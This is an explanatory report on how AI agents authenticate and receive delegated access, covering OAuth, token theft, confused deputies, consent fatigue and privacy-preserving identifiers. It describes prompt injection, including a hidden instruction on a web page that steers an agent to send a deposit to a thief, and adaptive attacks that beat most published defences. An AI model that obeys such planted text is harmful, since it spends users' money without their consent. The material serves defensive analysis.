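Suppose an anchor vouches for ten associations, each with 100 member companies. A thief who steals one company's key can impersonate that company's agents. A thief with an association's key can supply false keys for its 100 members, and one with the anchor's key can do so for all 1,000. Browsers have the same problem with certificate authorities, but here the damage from one association's key stays within its own branch if the anchor limits which names that association may vouch for. The standard allows such limits but leaves the anchor to set them. If hotels accept several anchors, a break-in at the weakest could again endanger everyone.

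The OpenID Foundation wants services to refuse a login if any of these checks fails, rather than silently fall back on keys they stored earlier. This closes the gap that made browsers' revocation checks useless, but it also means that a long failure at an anchor would cause an outage for every company below it. Statements that stay valid for a day or two would keep logins working during a short failure, though an expelled member would also keep its access for that long.

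The second proposal, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, is a draft from the IETF's OAuth group. (JWT, for JSON Web Token, is the format of most ID tokens.) The draft covers companies that use one identity provider for many outside services. Suppose an employee logs in to an AI assistant through her employer's provider, and the assistant needs her calendar, which another firm hosts.

1. The assistant gives the provider proof of her login and asks for access to the calendar.
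2. The provider checks the employer's policy, then signs a short-lived assertion that names the employee, the assistant and the calendar service.
3. The assistant presents the assertion to the calendar service, which makes the usual checks and issues an access token of its own.

The employee doesn't have to click through a consent screen, and the employer can refuse the request or stop granting new ones. A thief who steals the calendar's access token can use it only at the calendar, but one who steals the provider's key can sign assertions for every service that trusts the provider. Closing the account doesn't cancel access tokens the calendar has already issued, which work until they expire unless the provider warns the calendar. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals standard covers such warnings, and the Cyber Safety Review Board urged cloud companies to adopt it.

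The two proposals complement each other. The grant relies on the calendar service already trusting the employer's provider, which is usually true of software the employer pays for and rarely true of a hotel that an agent contacts once. OpenID Federation could establish trust between the provider and such a hotel, but it doesn't determine what the agent may do there.

### Checks to repeat on every call

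A website usually checks the ID token once and then recognises the browser by a cookie. An agent may make thousands of calls after its login, some of them hours later, so a service needs to check the access token on every call. It should confirm that the signature is valid, the key belongs to the right issuer and tenant, the token is meant for this service and hasn't expired, and its scope covers the requested action. An ordinary server can do all this in well under a millisecond without contacting another server.

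An OAuth extension called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) lets a caller sign each request with a private key that the provider has linked to the token. A copied token is then useless without that key. DPoP doesn't stop a forger who has the provider's signing key, because the forger can link a false token to their own private key.

To catch a forged token, a service has to check whether the provider ever issued it. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that Google records most of the tokens it issues in a database and looks them up when they come back. Outside services that rely on a cloud company's provider can sometimes check too, through an OAuth procedure called introspection, which lets a service ask the issuer about a token. The Board's statement that this can't work for them is therefore too strong as a general rule. But not every provider offers introspection, and it would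 catch a forgery only if the provider looked in its records instead of checking the signature again. Using it on every call also makes each call depend on the provider being available, so a reasonable compromise is to ask only before payments, deletions and changes to permissions.

The service also shouldn't keep granting access based on an old check. After Microsoft cancelled the stolen consumer key, it had to clear stored data from several systems to invalidate credentials the thieves had already obtained with it.

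### What changes when agents log in

Signing keys will be stolen again when agents use them, because their providers use the same kind of keys, and the consequences will probably be worse. An attacker who logs in as a purchasing agent can place orders all night, while logging in as a diplomat exposes the diplomat's mail. FireEye could ask its employee about the second phone, but an agent may have no owner who knows what it did yesterday. Providers could reduce the harm by using separate keys for each customer and regularly comparing their records with the services' records. Large providers already have the means to offer both.

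Missing checks are a worse problem for agents. Microsoft wrote both the identity provider and the mail service and still failed to check that a token's signing key belonged to its issuer. The Cyber Safety Review Board partly blamed the variety of software Microsoft used to check tokens. Agents connect to thousands of small tool servers whose developers may each write their own checks, and a fleet of agents can find and use a server with a missing check much faster than a person could. Well-tested shared software would help, though a fault in it would affect everyone who used it.

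Outages at the sign-on provider are also worse for agents than for people. A nurse who can't open the rota site can phone the ward, but an agent without a token can do nothing, and many agents retrying at once can delay the provider's recovery. Agents that control something urgent need a second provider or a person who can take over.

Once a company enrols its agents with a single sign-on provider, the agents have fewer credentials scattered across many services, the problem single sign-on was meant to solve. They can log in every few minutes without inconvenience, and closing one account can stop an agent almost everywhere. Until they are enrolled, agents that run on shared API keys are in the same position as Snowflake's customers, with old secrets in many places and no second check.

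## Delegated access from user to agent to sub-agent

Single sign-on can establish which agent is calling a service, but the agent also needs permission to read a user's calendar or spend their money. In the mid-2000s, websites often got such permission by asking for the user's password. The review site Yelp, for example, asked new users for their email password so it could look for friends in their address books.

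A site that has a user's password can do everything the user can. It has to store the password in readable form to use it again. The user can shut out one site only by changing the password, which also shuts out every other site she gave it to. A group of web developers wrote the first version of OAuth in 2007 to end this password sharing.

With OAuth, the app instead sends the user to the service that holds her data. She logs in there, sees what the app wants to do, and agrees or refuses. She can later cancel that app's access without affecting other apps' access.

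### Giving an agent your password

Many people now give AI agents their passwords, much as Yelp's users once gave Yelp their email passwords. Fisher and Galluzzo of NIST blame the pressure to get an agent running quickly. Their post draws on public comments and conversations with the industry and gives no figures, so it doesn't show how common the habit is.

Fisher and Galluzzo expect the problem to be harder to solve for consumers than inside companies. An employer can give each agent its own account, but a shop has no control over its customers' agents and may not be able to tell an agent from a customer if both use the same login. The FIDO Alliance, which writes standards for logging in without passwords, is working on login keys for agents that are tied to their users, but this work is at an early stage. Fisher and Galluzzo think people will keep sharing passwords until the secure method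 is also the easy one.

Agents can get hold of logins in less obvious ways. A programming agent running on someone's laptop under her account has her access to files and services without anyone typing a password. The MCP standard also lets a tool ask the user for more information during a task. Under the standard's rules, tools should not use this feature to request sensitive information, but a malicious tool can do so anyway.

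### Scopes, bearer tokens and proof of possession

OAuth limits an app's access only as precisely as the service's scope labels allow, and many of these are broad. GitHub's `repo` scope covers reading and changing every private project the user can reach, so a user can't use it to limit an agent to fixing one project. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests replaces the label with a structured description of the permitted action, such as a payment of up to £50 to a named account.

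DPoP, the extension that makes a copied token useless without the caller's private key, works in four steps:

1. The app generates a key pair and sends the public key with its request for a token.
2. The issuer puts a fingerprint of that public key into the token.
3. With each call, the app sends the token and a short note, signed with the private key, that contains the web address, the time, a fingerprint of the token and a number it has never used before.
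4. The service checks the note's signature and compares the key with the fingerprint in the token.

The note is valid only for that address and moment, so someone who intercepts one call can't make another, but someone who copies both the token and the private key can make as many calls as they like.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat program that companies put on their websites. Many of these companies linked it to Salesforce, where they kept records about their own clients. Each link gave Salesloft, Drift's owner, an OAuth token for that company's data.

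Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the OAuth tokens, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's alert *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. From 8 to 18 August, they used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* reports that up to 700 customers were affected.

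CyberInsider reports that the thieves exported whole categories of records, including support cases, and searched them for more credentials, such as passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud and Snowflake. Companies often paste such secrets into support requests. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them.

Salesloft announced a security issue on 20 August and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the old tokens. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that the notice did not mention that the tokens had been stolen. Google disclosed the theft six days later and found no flaw in Salesforce itself. Google then discovered that the thieves had also used tokens for Drift's other connections. According to Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025), Google advised customers to treat all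 of these tokens as compromised.

The identity company Okta was also a target, but it had set Salesforce to accept its tokens only from a list of network addresses. The thieves connected from elsewhere, and Salesforce refused them. DPoP would also have blocked them if Drift had kept its private keys in hardware that doesn't release them. If Drift had stored the keys beside the tokens, the thieves would probably have taken both.

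With OAuth, Drift's customers didn't have to hand over passwords, and they could cancel Drift's access without changing anything else. But OAuth did not reduce the number of customers who depended on one company's security.

### The confused deputy

Whoever held a Drift token could use it, so the thieves needed a copy. An attacker can also get a program to misuse its legitimate access, without stealing a credential. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

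Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file there. Customers could also name a file for the compiler to write debugging information to. One customer named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer didn't have permission to change this file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

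Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the customer's permission to write to the customer's files and Tymshare's permission to write to its own directory, and it couldn't indicate which it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two.

He preferred a system built on capabilities, objects that each identify a file and give permission to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. Since the customer had no capability for the billing file, they could not have directed the compiler to it.

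An AI agent that reads a web page is in the same position as the compiler, because its access comes from the user but some of the text that steers it comes from strangers. Suppose an agent holds a valid payment token and opens a restaurant's page containing hidden instructions for AI agents to send a deposit to a stranger's account. If the agent follows them, the payment service receives a genuine token from the right agent for an amount within the token's limit, so every credential check passes and gives no grounds for refusing the payment.

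Hardy's compiler took outside input at one known point, a file name, which a programmer could have checked, whereas an agent takes outside input in every sentence it reads. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security company Semgrep, predicts that agents will multiply confused deputies "at superhuman rates" and recommends capabilities to prevent this. Under that approach, for instance, a sub-agent that only reads restaurant pages would get no payment token.

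Capabilities would prevent many of these attacks. However, Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities, though they work differently from access lists, can't stop every confused-deputy attack. An attacker who can't hand a program a particular file may still influence which of the program's own files it writes to, or what it writes there. Similarly, an agent that has to make a payment can be tricked into paying the wrong person.

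Training models to ignore planted instructions helps, but attackers adapt. In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time by adapting their attacks to each one, although the papers that introduced the defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The following month Anthropic reported that an adaptive attacker still succeeded about 1% of the time against its browser agent. An agent that opens thousands of pages therefore needs a limit on the damage one successful attack can do.

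### Binance's own AI tool

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and news reports said they had used the company's own AI tool in the theft. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises the report Binance published on 3 November. In September someone posing as a project director contacted a Binance software engineer through a job site. After two interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding "assignment" onto his work computer, which installed malicious software. On 20 October the attackers used this computer to reach an internal AI tool, and through it compromised the computers of two colleagues who worked on Binance's wallets. One of them had a token that let him install software on the wallet system. Nine days later the attackers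 used the token to run a script that sent out the money.

Binance's first statement, its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, mentioned a compromised laptop but no AI tool. The later report still doesn't explain what the tool did. The attackers may have planted text for it to read, or they may have typed ordinary requests while logged in as the engineer, so the evidence doesn't establish that the theft was a prompt injection.

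The tool may well have been a confused deputy, though. If it could reach the two colleagues' computers and the engineer could not, it gave that access to whoever was using his computer. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the tool was the only new element, because the other steps needed no AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the final step used stolen credentials, much like the Drift theft.

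### A dinner with a £200 limit

Suppose Nadia asks an agent to organise a birthday dinner. She lets it read her calendar and make payments of up to £200. The agent finds a restaurant and starts a sub-agent to pay the deposit, with a limit of £50. The provider where Nadia has her account issues tokens for both the calendar service and the payment service.

| Field | Agent's calendar token | Agent's payment token | Sub-agent's payment token |
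|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Nadia | Nadia | Nadia |
| Holder | Agent | Agent | Sub-agent, appointed by the agent |
| Valid at | Calendar service | Payment service | Payment service |
| Permission | Read events | Pay up to £200 in total | Pay up to £50 in total |
| Expires | 18:00 | 18:00 | 17:15 |
| Tied to | Agent's key | Agent's key | Sub-agent's key |
| Grant number | 7301 | 7301 | 7301 |

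The agent needs separate tokens so that a dishonest calendar service can't use the one it receives to make payments.

The agent gets the sub-agent's token through token exchange, by sending the provider its own payment token, proof of the sub-agent's identity and the limits it wants on the new token. The provider checks that the sub-agent's £50 limit is within the agent's £200 limit and that the new token won't outlast the old one, then signs it. The token-exchange standard, RFC 8693, leaves these checks to each provider's policy, so a careless provider could issue a sub-agent's token with a higher limit than the agent's.

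When the sub-agent asks to pay a £45 deposit, the payment service makes these checks:

1. The token passes the usual checks on its signature, intended service and expiry time.
2. The sub-agent has signed the request with the key to which the token is tied.
3. The payment, added to whatever the sub-agent has already spent, is within £50.
4. All payments under grant 7301, including this one, come to no more than £200.
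5. Nadia hasn't cancelled the grant.

The fourth check is easy to overlook. If the agent started ten sub-agents with £50 each, each sub-agent's token would be narrower than the agent's own, but together they would allow £500 of spending. A signed token can't track spending, so the payment service has to keep a running total for the grant.

The check on the total can also fail if two payments arrive together. Suppose the agent tries to pay £180 for a private room at the moment the sub-agent tries to pay the £45 deposit. Two of the service's computers each look up the total, find that Nadia has spent nothing, and approve the payment, so she pays £225. To prevent this, the service has to check the total and reserve the money in a single step. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a system that does this by reserving the amount against both the per-payment limit and the overall limit, then issuing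 a single-use credential.

Companies have built some of these parts for shopping. *Provable Authority* describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs a "mandate" that contains a fingerprint of the transaction. If a shop changed the price or the goods, the transaction would no longer match the fingerprint. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, standardises the checkout.

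Even with all these checks, planted text could trick the sub-agent into sending the deposit to a thief. Nadia would lose at most £50, far less than she could lose if the agent had her bank password. If the provider also named the restaurant's account in the token, the payment service would reject a payment to the thief. This works because someone chose the payee before the sub-agent read anything from a stranger, so it can't help while an agent is still comparing restaurants.

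### What OAuth lacks for several hops

In Nadia's case, one provider issued every token. Suppose instead that the sub-agent belongs to another company with its own provider. That provider accepts the agent's token and signs a new one for the sub-agent. The payment service receives only the new token, so it has to trust the second provider's claim that Nadia agreed to anything. An intruder at the second provider could write a £5,000 limit into the new token, and the payment service would have nothing to check it against.

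RFC 8693 lets a token list the earlier agents in a chain, but it requires services to treat that list as informational and base their decisions on the current holder. Even if the payment service knows that a thief has hijacked Nadia's agent and can see that agent's name in the sub-agent's token, the standard gives it no way to refuse the request for that reason.

A service could verify the whole chain if each party signed its own step. The provider would sign a statement that the agent's key may spend up to £200 for Nadia. The agent would sign a statement that the sub-agent's key may spend up to £50, and the sub-agent would sign the payment request. The payment service would receive all three, check the signatures and confirm that the key named in each statement had signed the next message. The lowest limit in the chain would apply. An intruder at the sub-agent's company could spend up to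 £50 but couldn't raise the limit, though a thief with the agent's key could still delegate the full £200.

In 2014 Arnar Birgisson and colleagues at Google described a similar, compact scheme called macaroons. The payment service keeps a secret number k and computes s₀ = H(k, grant), where H is a fingerprint function that nobody can run backwards. To add a limit, the agent computes s₁ = H(s₀, "up to £50") and passes on s₁ with the text of the grant and the limit, but keeps s₀ to itself. The sub-agent can add further limits in the same way, but it can't remove the £50 limit because it would have to work out s₀ from s₁. The payment service can use k to repeat the calculation and compare the results. Anyone else would need k to do this and could then forge grants, so macaroons suit a single service better than a group of companies.

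The IETF is working on several parts of this problem. NIST points to one of these efforts, Transaction Tokens, which are meant to carry permission along a chain of calls and narrow it on the way. When a request first enters a company's systems, a central service issues a short-lived signed token that records who made the request and for what purpose. Each program passes the token to the next, and none of them can change it undetected. The design covers one company or a group that shares a trusted issuer. The IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) is defining how programs on different systems identify themselves to one another.

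The IETF's OAuth group has a method called identity chaining for carrying delegated access from one company to another. The first company's provider signs a grant addressed to the second company's provider, which checks it and issues its own token. The grant is similar to the login assertion an employer's provider uses to vouch for an AI assistant. Identity chaining gives the second provider good evidence of what Nadia allowed, but the payment service at the end still receives only the last provider's token.

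### A delegation that the user signs

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed a way for services to verify that a user has authorized an agent. Their design adds two tokens to the ID token that people already use to log in. An agent-ID token describes the agent, including its capabilities and limits. A delegation token, which the user signs, contains the permissions, an expiry time, and fingerprints of the ID token and the agent-ID token. If someone swapped in a different agent, the fingerprint of its description would not match the one in the delegation token, and the service would reject the tokens.

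A description of the agent can also prevent honest mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor's agent that can read only text logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary login. The portal shows it everything, including a specialist's video. The doctor overlooks the standard note that the agent did not use all the information, and risks a wrong treatment. If the agent's credential had listed its limits, the portal could have asked a person to watch the video.

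When one agent passes work to another, South and colleagues propose that the second agent read the first one's plain-language instructions and reply with exact permissions, such as read-only access to two columns of a table. The first agent or the user then approves them. The researchers concede that plain language is too unreliable to be the only control, so they would enforce limits on data and tools with ordinary software. If the first agent approves the permissions, text planted to manipulate it could also influence the approval. Having the user approve them avoids this but interrupts the user again.

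The proposal also requires users to have a signing key. Estonians have one on their ID cards, but most people elsewhere don't. A company would probably sign the document for them, and services would again rely on that company's word. The paper acknowledges that users may also have to log in separately to authorise an agent at each service, as they do when they set up a new email program.

A signed limit might also matter in court. Under the doctrine of apparent authority in US agency law, a principal can be bound by what a reasonable outsider believed her representative could do, even if she never agreed to it. If Nadia's agent ordered a £400 dinner with a token that only said "payments", the restaurant could argue that it had reason to believe she had approved. That argument would be much weaker if the restaurant had seen a £200 limit. South and colleagues say it is uncertain how courts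 will apply these rules to AI agents.

### Consent fatigue

A narrow token sometimes stops an agent in the middle of a job, and the agent can then ask the user for more access. NIST warns that users who are asked too often learn to click "allow" without reading. Fisher and Galluzzo compare this to "MFA bombing", in which a thief who has someone's password keeps sending login prompts to the victim's phone until the victim approves one.

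Attackers can break into an account by trying to log in repeatedly until the user approves a prompt. An attacker got into Uber's systems this way in September 2022, when a contractor refused the first prompts but eventually accepted one. Microsoft reported that year that about 1% of users approve such a prompt the first time they see it. If each prompt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 prompts succeeded would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

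People pay little attention to software permissions. In 2012 Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that 17% of participants in a laboratory study looked at the permissions list when installing an Android app. In a separate survey, 3% of respondents correctly answered all the questions about what permissions meant. But design makes a large difference. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings and found that people clicked through 70% of Chrome's certificate warnings but only 33% of Firefox's.

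Most of the evidence on AI agents comes from Anthropic and concerns programmers. In 2026 the company reported that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. Most requests may deserve approval, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Another Anthropic study found that new users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving each step to watching the work, which is a reasonable way to supervise an agent unless it can do harm too quickly for the user to interrupt.

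One answer is to make each prompt harder to approve by mistake. Microsoft now shows a number on the login screen that the user must type into her phone, so someone who hasn't tried to log in has nothing to type. European payment rules require a bank to show the customer the amount and the payee, and to tie her approval to both. An agent's payment could work the same way, as long as the payment service supplies the details. If the agent wrote the description, a hijacked agent could present a payment to a thief as a restaurant deposit.

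The other answer is to ask less often, by having the user approve a plan before the agent starts. NIST mentions such "flight plans" as a way to reduce consent fatigue. South and colleagues describe a similar procedure for files. The user writes that the agent may use the folders for one project but not the financial ones, a model turns this into exact rules, and the user checks them once. The agent asks again only about cases the rules don't cover.

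Setting limits in advance reduces the number of permission requests. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that confining its programming agent to chosen files and network addresses cut these requests by 84% in its own use. Suppose a user carefully reads only ten requests a day. If the agent makes 100 requests that day and one is harmful, she has a one in ten chance of catching it. With 16 requests, her chance rises to five in eight. But if the harmful action falls within the approved limits, it triggers no request, so she has no chance to catch it.

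Making the plan before reading anything from strangers also protects the agent from planted text. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues tested this with a system called CaMeL. One model, which sees only the user's request, writes the plan as a short program. Another model reads web pages and emails but can't use tools. The software labels every piece of information with its source and applies rules, such as a ban on paying an account number that came from a web page. CaMeL completed 77% of the test tasks with a guarantee against such attacks, while the same agent without protection completed 84%.

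The plan can still be wrong. South and colleagues point out that users may miss small errors when a model translates their wishes into rules, and that long rules are harder to check. A plan can also go out of date. Permission to use "the project folders" may cover a salary folder that somebody adds next month.

### Which delegation failures grow with agents

People share passwords with AI agents for the same reasons they shared them with services like Yelp on the early web. A password works for whoever types it, so an agent can fill in a login form, and many shops and public offices still give agents no other way in. Services can end the practice as they did before, by offering a route that is easier than sharing a password.

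Theft of stored tokens can do more harm when the agent is a personal assistant. Drift held mostly sales records, but an assistant is more useful the more accounts its owner connects, so its developer may hold tokens for her mail, files and payments. Developers can reduce the risk more easily than individuals can, because agents in a data centre have fixed network addresses and access to hardware that protects keys. A simple list of allowed addresses was enough to protect Okta in 2025.

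The confused deputy problem is much worse with agents. At Tymshare, the attacker had to be a customer who knew the name of the billing file, but anyone who can publish a web page or send an email can try to steer an agent. Narrow tokens limit the damage from a successful attack, and a plan made in advance can block some attacks. Neither helps much when the agent's job is to find and pay unfamiliar sellers.

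Long chains of delegation are also a worse problem with agents than with people. When a company hires a contractor who hires another, people sign papers over days and can phone one another. Agents can pass a permission through several companies in seconds, and the service at the end can check only the last delegation. Estonia's mandates would show who gave an agent authority over a tax return, but a public register can't hold an entry for every sub-agent that pays a deposit.

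Consent fatigue grows because an agent can ask for approval at every step of a task, while a person logs in only a few times a day. Approving a plan eases the problem for routine jobs, such as paying the same suppliers every month. For an open-ended job, the user must choose between broad limits, which a thief could exploit, and frequent prompts, which she will eventually stop reading.

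## Linking people's activity through their agents

A service uses a delegation token to identify the person an agent works for. If every service receives the same name or number for that person, anyone who obtains the records of two services can link the person's activity across them, even if the person had good reason to keep it separate.

Suppose Nadia's agent runs errands for her at three businesses:

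| Business | What its records show | One identifier everywhere | A separate identifier at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | Antenatal vitamins every month | 5520 | 81c4 |
| Job site | Applications for posts in Leeds | 5520 | f09a |
| Letting agency | Search for a two-bedroom flat from March | 5520 | 37de |

A data broker who buys all three lists under the number 5520 can work out that a pregnant woman is about to leave her job and move to Leeds. If one list includes her name, he can also identify her. With separate identifiers, the records look like three unrelated customers, unless the lists share something else, such as an email address or a card number. A number shared across fifty services links all 1,225 possible pairs of records (50 × 49 / 2).

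The tokens for Nadia's birthday dinner had this weakness because her calendar and payment services both received her name and the grant number 7301. Her provider could have given each service its own label for her and for the grant, because only the payment service needs a common number to add up what the agent and its sub-agent spend.

### How ID numbers spread

Function creep is the gradual expansion of a system to purposes beyond those announced at its start. Britain issued identity cards in 1939 for conscription, rationing and security. By 1950, 39 government agencies were using the records, and the police routinely asked motorists for their cards. In 1951, judges upheld the conviction of Clarence Willcock, a motorist who had refused to show his card, but criticised the police for using a wartime law in this way. The government scrapped the cards the next year.

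India introduced Aadhaar mainly to get welfare benefits to the right people. Within a few years the government also wanted the number for tax returns, bank accounts and mobile phones, and the Aadhaar Act of 2016 let private companies ask for it under a contract. K.S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, and other petitioners challenged the whole scheme. On 26 September 2018 the Supreme Court upheld most of it by four votes to one but restricted its uses. Parliament and the government have since allowed some of those uses again.

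| Use of Aadhaar | 2018 judgment | Later law |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare benefits | The state may require it | Unchanged |
| Tax returns | The state may require it | Unchanged |
| Bank accounts and mobile phones | The state may not require it | A 2019 act lets banks and phone companies accept it from customers who agree |
| Other private companies | They may not demand it by contract | Rules from January 2025 let companies apply to use it, with travel, hospitality and health among the government's examples |

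The majority thought the state was unlikely to build profiles of people, partly because UIDAI, which runs the register, records that a check took place but not its purpose. The judges also cut the time UIDAI may keep those records from five years to six months. Justice D.Y. Chandrachud, who dissented, was more worried about other organisations' databases. He argued that once they all contain the number, anyone with access to several can reconstruct a person's life. His argument fits the way records get joined, since a bank and a phone company can match their customer lists even if UIDAI doesn't know why the bank checked a number.

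Since the judgment, private use has returned mostly through consent. Consent protects customers who can easily show a passport instead, but it offers little protection to those who would have to make a second trip to bring other documents.

### What login providers learn

A login provider can see which sites a person logs in to, and when, without matching any lists. When a nurse opens her hospital's rota site through single sign-on, the hospital's provider records the visit. Employers have good reason to keep such records, which can reveal that an account has been stolen. But Google and Facebook also provide logins for dating sites, debt advisers and clinics. Even if they never misuse the records, a court can demand them or a thief can copy them.

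Agents make these records much more detailed. Suppose an agent works for eight hours with ten services and renews its token for each service every five minutes. It contacts the provider 12 × 8 × 10 = 960 times a day, and the provider can tell from its log, to within five minutes, which services the agent was using on her behalf. Short token lifetimes limit what a thief can do with a stolen token, so security and privacy conflict here. The agent could instead renew with the service itself after the first login, but the provider could then no longer cut the agent off quickly.

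### A different identifier for each service

A pairwise identifier is a different identifier for the same person at each service. The OpenID Connect standard describes a simple way for a login provider to produce them:

1. The provider takes the service's domain, such as pharmacy.example, and the user's internal account number.
2. It adds a secret that it never shares.
3. It computes a fingerprint of all three together and sends this to the service as the user's identifier.

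The pharmacy gets the same identifier at every visit, so it can recognise a returning customer. The job site gets an unrelated identifier because it has a different domain. Without the secret, separate identifiers would protect nobody, because account numbers are easy to guess. One modern graphics card can compute the fingerprints of all trillion possible Aadhaar numbers in about a minute.

UIDAI adopted a version of this in 2018. Many companies that check an Aadhaar number now receive a token specific to them and are not allowed to store the number itself. Austria goes further and derives a different number for each area of government, so the tax office and the health service hold different numbers for the same citizen. Estonia uses the same code for a person everywhere.

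Among the large login providers, Facebook has given each app its own identifier for a user since 2014, while Google sends every service the same number for a given user. Either way, the service often also gets the user's email address, which links their records across services just as well. Apple offers users a substitute address that forwards mail to their real one.

Pairwise identifiers keep services from linking a person's accounts by comparing lists, but the provider can still link them because it computed all the identifiers. They also give little protection if the records themselves are distinctive. In 2015 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied three months of card payments by 1.1 million people, with the names removed. Knowing the shop and the day of four purchases was enough to single out 90% of the people.

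### Proving one fact at a time

Selective disclosure lets a person prove one fact from a credential and hide the rest. For example, Nadia could prove she is over 18 when buying wine online without showing the credential's other details.

1. A government office lists facts about her, including her name, her date of birth and "over 18". It adds a long random number to each fact and computes a fingerprint of each pair.
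2. The office signs the list of fingerprints together with a public key from her phone. It sends her the signed list, the facts and the random numbers.
3. Her phone sends the shop the signed list, the fact "over 18" and the random number that goes with it.
4. The shop computes the fingerprint, finds it in the list and checks the office's signature.
5. The phone signs a fresh number from the shop, so a thief can't reuse a copied list.

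Without the random numbers, the shop could work out her birth date by computing the fingerprint of every date in the past century, about 36,500 of them, and seeing which one was in the list. The office takes no part in the purchase, so, unlike a login provider, it doesn't learn that she bought wine.

A 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer its residents, by the end of 2026, a digital wallet that works roughly this way. Services may not refuse a pseudonym unless the law requires them to identify the customer. The regulation also forbids issuers, including governments, from obtaining data that would let them track what people do with their wallets, unless those people give permission.

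*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the technology does not yet enforce that ban. A credential carries the same signature each time its holder presents it, so two shops that compare signatures can tell that they served the same person. An issuer that obtains a shop's records can recognise its own signature and look up the holder's name. Issuers can hand out batches of single-use credentials, which stops shops from matching signatures but still lets the issuer identify the holder. In 2001 Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published a way for people to prove that they hold a signature without showing it. Cryptographers urged the EU in 2024 to use this kind of credential, but the security chips in most phones do not support it.

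He and colleagues have a stake in this comparison because they helped build a rival system. They also raise a fair practical objection to wallets for agents. A person can decide what to reveal to a wine shop, but she can't approve each of the thousands of such decisions her agent may make.

### China's system for anonymous but traceable agents

The Chinese system hides the identity of an agent's owner from businesses but not from the state. Two government bodies each hold half of the link between a person and an agent. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, verifies people through its national online ID service. The State Information Center (SIC), a planning agency's data centre, registers the agents.

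1. A woman who wants to register an agent opens SIC's app, which sends her to the police ministry's service. The service checks her identity, including her face.
2. The service tells SIC that she is a real person and gives it a reference number. SIC always gets the same number for her, and any other organisation gets a different one.
3. She installs SIC's connector, a small program, on her own computer. Her agent generates a key pair and registers the public key with SIC.
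4. SIC issues a credential stating that a verified person stands behind that key. China's internet registry, CNNIC, gives the agent an address that looks like an email address.
5. When the agent calls a service that wants accountability, it presents a fresh proof based on the credential. The service checks the proof and keeps it.

If the agent defrauds a shop, the shop can give its stored proof to the authorities. An investigator then requires SIC to hand over the reference number for that agent, and requires the police ministry to say whose number it is.

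| Who | What they hold | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Police ministry | Reference number and the person's name | Her agents |
| SIC | Reference number and her agents' keys and addresses | Her name |
| CNNIC | Each agent's address and key | Her name and the reference number |
| A shop the agent visits | The agent's address and what it did there | Her name and the reference number |
| An investigator after a trace | Everything needed to connect the agent to her | |

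This protects owners better than a single database of agents and owners would. Shops can't leak or sell names they never receive, and a thief who copies one agency's records gets only half of the information needed to link an agent to its owner. Tracing someone also leaves a record at both agencies.

The researchers acknowledge that the separation is institutional, not cryptographic. It depends on two offices following rules, and no technical control blocks an improper request. One state controls both offices and can compel them to cooperate. Each agency may log its own step, but nobody can combine the logs to review complete traces, and the system doesn't tell people when they have been traced. The researchers concede that a cryptographic scheme requiring several bodies to each use a share of a key would resist abuse better. They say it would have required rebuilding the national ID service,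 and that the state would probably have chosen the keyholders anyway.

The split looks even weaker in an ordinary police investigation, because one of the two requests goes to the investigator's own ministry. SIC's half also involves more than the government, because a joint venture runs the registry and one of its shareholders is Red Date Technology, a Hong Kong company.

The system also leaves several ways to link a person's activity. All of one person's agents share the same reference number, so SIC can combine their activity into a profile without a name. Each agent also has the same address at every service, so businesses that pool their records can follow it from one service to the next. He et al. acknowledge that an agent that books one household's appointments may reveal its owner through its activity. Sub-agents that use the same connector share their parent's key, so a proof can't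 show which of them acted, and services can tell that they are related.

SIC can also block all of one person's agents by cancelling the credentials under her number. The rules allow this only at the request of authorised government agencies, but no one has settled which agencies qualify or how the owner could appeal. Blocking may matter to more people than tracing, since an official could block someone's agents without learning her name.

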